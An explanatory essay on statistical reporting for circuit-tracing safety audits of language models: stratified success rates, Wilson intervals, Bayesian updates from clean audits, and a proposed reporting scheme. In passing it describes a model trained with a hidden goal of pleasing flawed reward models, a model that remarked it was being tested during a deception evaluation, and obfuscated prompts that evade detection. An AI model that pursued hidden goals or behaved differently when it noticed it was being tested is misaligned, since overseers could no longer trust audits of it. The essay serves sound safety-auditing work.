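Suppose a team tries circuit tracing on 80 ordinary prompts and 20 obfuscated ones (all numbers here are invented). It succeeds on 30% of the ordinary prompts and 5% of the obfuscated ones. The overall success rate is

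$$\frac{80 \times 0.30 + 20 \times 0.05}{100} = \frac{24 + 1}{100} = 25\%$$

A reader who sees only the overall 25% can't tell this method from one that succeeds on 25% of each kind of prompt. For an auditor investigating obfuscated prompts, the second method would succeed five times as often.

The average also depends on the mix of prompts. With 50 ordinary prompts and 50 obfuscated ones, the same method would score 17.5%. With 95 ordinary prompts and 5 obfuscated ones, it would score almost 29%. A team could therefore report an improvement from one year to the next without changing the method.

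Birardi and Paulo's results are a real example of this effect. Pooling all 2,762 swaps would have given a success rate of about 70%, because 89% of the swaps were about state capitals. Readers could not tell from this figure that the method failed on four out of five swaps about painters.

A safety auditor needs the success rate for the kind of prompt on which circuit tracing works worst, because people who want to misuse a model can choose to write that kind of prompt. Weighting each kind of prompt by how common it is in normal use doesn't provide this rate. If one user in a thousand sends obfuscated requests, for example, those requests barely affect the average.

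### How much twenty prompts can show

Splitting a test into kinds leaves fewer prompts in each, which makes the rates less certain. *Wilson intervals* are a standard way to express this uncertainty. For a success rate $p$ on $n$ prompts, the interval runs between

$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If we repeated the test many times with new random prompts, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true success rate.

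| Successes | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 20 | 25% | 11% to 47% |
| 1 of 20 | 5% | 1% to 24% |
| 0 of 20 | 0% | 0% to 16% |
| 24 of 80 | 30% | 21% to 41% |
| 10 of 200 | 5% | 3% to 9% |

With 5 successes in 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to nearly 50%. Even if all 20 attempts fail, the true rate could be as high as 16%. The familiar formula, $p \pm z\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, works badly for samples this small. For 1 success in 20, it gives a range from −5% to 15%, although a success rate can't be negative.

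*Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) recommends Wilson intervals for every rate, fixed random seeds, and predictions registered in advance. These recommendations come from a checklist for future runs, so they describe a goal more than current practice.

These intervals account only for random sampling error. If researchers pick prompts on which they expect tracing to work, a larger sample will narrow the interval around a misleading rate.

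The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent. Twenty scrambled versions of the same request aren't twenty independent tests, because they may all succeed or fail for the same reason. Similarly, the 2,450 swaps between state capitals involve only 50 states, and many of the failures share a target. Swaps almost never got the model to name the capitals of Nevada, Maine, New Hampshire, Vermont or Alaska. An interval that treats all the swaps as independent would be much too narrow.

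### What a clean audit shows

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model contains a certain harmful mechanism, then builds attribution graphs and finds no sign of it. How much should this lower the estimate?

If 100 of 1,000 such models have the mechanism and the method would reveal it 25% of the time, the auditor catches 25 and misses 75. Assuming no false alarms, the other 900 models also look clean. Of the 975 clean results, 75 are for harmful models, so a clean result lowers the probability that a model has the mechanism from 10% to 7.7%. If the method would reveal the mechanism 5% of the time, the probability falls only to 9.5%.

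In general, let $\pi$ be the prior probability, $s$ the chance that the method reveals the mechanism if it exists, and $f$ the chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. Then

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s) + (1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

If the method raises no false alarms, it would have to reveal the mechanism about 53% of the time for a clean result to halve the probability that the mechanism is present, from 10% to 5%. If it revealed the mechanism 90% of the time, a clean result would lower the probability to 1.1%. False alarms make a clean result less reassuring. If the method reveals the mechanism 25% of the time but also raises a false alarm for 20% of harmless models, a clean result lowers the probability only to 9.4%.

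Lindsey and colleagues reached a similar view in March 2025, without giving numbers. They discuss using circuit tracing in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. They write that finding no problem would probably support only a "very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous, because they might well have missed one.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" estimates that its method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts, but that rate isn't the same as $s$, so 7.7% isn't the right figure for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The chance of revealing a harmful mechanism could be lower, because the mechanism might operate mostly on unusual prompts or through features that the dictionary lacks. It could be higher if the auditor has a specific suspicion and only needs to check one step of the computation.

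An auditor would normally look at more than one prompt, which could make a clean result much stronger evidence. If each of ten graphs had an independent 25% chance of revealing the mechanism, there would be only a 5.6% chance that none of them showed it, and ten clean graphs would lower the probability that it is present from 10% to 0.6%. But if the dictionary has no feature for the mechanism, it is likely to be missing from all ten graphs for the same reason. In the extreme case where either all the graphs reveal the mechanism or none do, ten clean graphs are no better than one, and the probability stays at 7.7%. More prompts therefore help less than the independent case suggests, unless the auditor also varies the kind of prompt or the dictionary.

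Researchers could estimate $s$ by giving auditors models with a known problem. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model whose training had given it a hidden goal of pleasing flawed *reward models*, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One of these flaws was a preference for chocolate in recipes, and the model suggested chocolate as the best ingredient for soup. In the graph, features related to the flaws had only a weak effect on this answer, while other pathways had stronger effects. When the researchers suppressed the flaw-related features, the model suggested vegetables instead.

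The researchers knew what the model's training had involved, so this example doesn't show how often they would have found the goal without that knowledge. Testing this would require many models, some with a hidden problem and some without, and auditors who didn't know which were which. The test would measure both $s$ and $f$. If some of the models showed their problem only on obfuscated prompts, it would also measure how much the method's sensitivity drops on those prompts.

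### A proposed reporting scheme

The scheme below is a proposal, not an established standard. It adapts parts of the evaluation framework by Barez and colleagues to attribution graphs. Under that framework, researchers first define the behavior and the success criteria, then compare the method with simple baselines and report every result, including failures.

Before building any graphs, the researchers fix a set of prompts and divide it into ordinary text, rare names, misspellings, obfuscated requests, and rare languages. They state which training text they are comparing the prompts with. They also record whether the model handles each prompt correctly, because a poor graph means something different when the model also fails on the prompt. They publish results for every prompt and label any prompts added later as exploratory.

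*The scores.* For each kind of prompt, they report the distribution of replacement and completeness scores instead of only the average, and say whether they calculated the scores before or after pruning. An invented example with 40 prompts of each kind might look like this:

| Kind of prompt | Informative graphs | 95% interval | Median replacement score | Lowest tenth at or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
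| Ordinary | 12 of 40 | 18% to 45% | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| Rare names | 6 of 40 | 7% to 29% | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Misspelled | 4 of 40 | 4% to 23% | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Obfuscated | 2 of 40 | 1% to 17% | 0.35 | 0.12 |

*The error by token.* A single score doesn't show where in the prompt the error nodes are. In the notation of the replacement score, the share of influence that starts in error nodes at token position $j$ is

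$$E_j = \frac{\sum_{s \in \text{errors at } j} I_s}{\sum_{s \in \text{tokens}} I_s + \sum_{s \in \text{errors}} I_s}$$

These shares add up to one minus the replacement score, so they total 0.4 if the score is 0.6. An auditor should worry more if 0.35 of that 0.4 is on the one garbled word than if the 0.4 is spread evenly over ten ordinary words. An error's position is only a rough guide, because attention can carry information from a garbled word to a later token, and the error may occur there.

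Before running each intervention, the researchers write down what they expect it to do. They then report how many predictions came true and how strong the interventions had to be. They run the same interventions on random features, as Birardi and Paulo did. They also change the prompt, for example by correcting a misspelling, to test what normally activates a feature.

At least two people should read each graph and record separately whether it explains the model's answer. Barez and colleagues suggest a more objective test, in which people predict the model's behavior on new inputs with and without the explanation. The difference in accuracy measures how useful the explanation is. Readers could also judge some graphs with shuffled feature labels. If they reported satisfying insight from those too, their reports on the real graphs would be weak evidence that the graphs explain the answers.

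The researchers set a rule in advance for when a graph is too incomplete to support a claim that something is absent. The rule might require a replacement score of at least 0.7 and no more than 0.1 of the influence from error nodes on the tokens under investigation. A graph that fails the rule counts as inconclusive.

Reporting inconclusive graphs separately from clean ones can make a large difference. Suppose that 25% of graphs pass the rule, and that these would reveal a harmful mechanism 90% of the time if one were present, while the rest would never reveal it. Suppose also that the probability of a harmful mechanism is 10% before the audit. If an auditor reports every graph without a finding as clean, a clean result lowers that probability only to 7.9%. If the auditor instead reports graphs that fail the rule as inconclusive, a clean result lowers it to 1.1%, and an inconclusive one leaves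 it at 10%. These figures assume that harmful mechanisms don't make graphs more likely to fail the rule. If they do, an inconclusive result is weak evidence that one is present.

The thresholds are arbitrary, a problem Barez and colleagues acknowledge in their own framework. Researchers could calibrate them on separate prompts by checking how often graphs with different scores miss a known mechanism. The rule shouldn't apply to positive findings. The hand-made Dallas diagram had a replacement score of just 0.30, but its features still changed most of the answers they were supposed to change.

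There is a precedent for calling a safety test inconclusive. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and related risks, evaluated an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model often remarked that it was being tested, so Apollo decided it couldn't learn much without substantial further experiments. Anthropic's system card reports that Apollo gave no formal assessment and said its tests should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

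The conclusion should cover only what the researchers examined. Barez and colleagues give the example of writing that they found no deception circuit among the nodes and edges with the top 10% of attribution scores, rather than that no such circuit exists. For unusual inputs, the conclusion should also name the kinds of prompts they tested.

### The case against fixed scores

Lindsey and colleagues argue that qualitative investigations are ultimately the best way to judge a method's value, just as a microscope's value depends on the discoveries it makes possible. They think interpretability researchers are still looking for the right concepts, so a benchmark fixed today might lead them to measure the wrong things more precisely.

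*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* supports this to some extent. The researchers expected Haiku to choose the rhyme in the carrot poem only when it reached the end of the line, but they found features for planned rhymes at the line break before it. If they had tested their hypothesis with prompts and success criteria fixed in advance, they might not have looked at the line break.

Fixed criteria can also lead to discoveries. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) describes an attempt to explain small language models using numerical thresholds set before the analysis. According to the paper, three of its most useful results came from clear failures to meet a threshold, which the researchers couldn't quietly turn into weaker claims. One was that, late in training, a common shortcut for estimating the effects of interventions ranked them in almost reverse order.

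Another objection is that people can improve a score without improving the explanation. If journals or regulators required a replacement score of 0.7, developers could reach it by allowing more features to be active, even if this made the graphs harder to read. They could also switch to neurons, or train a CLT to skip more of the model's intermediate steps. Splitting the results by kind of prompt doesn't prevent gaming, since a team could fill the "misspelled" category with easy typos.

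Several measures together are harder to game than one. Using more neurons would raise the replacement score but make it harder for readers to predict the model's behavior, and a CLT that skipped steps might fail the intervention tests. An outside group could also keep some of the prompts secret. All of this takes time and money, and Barez and colleagues warn that a full evaluation may be too expensive for large studies.

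How much of the scheme is worth the effort depends on the claim. A researcher who wants to show that Haiku can plan a rhyme needs one convincing example and good interventions, and it matters little how many other poems failed. A company that cites a clean graph as evidence that its model isn't deceiving anyone needs to know how often such graphs miss deception on that kind of prompt, so for its claim the failures are the most important part of the data.
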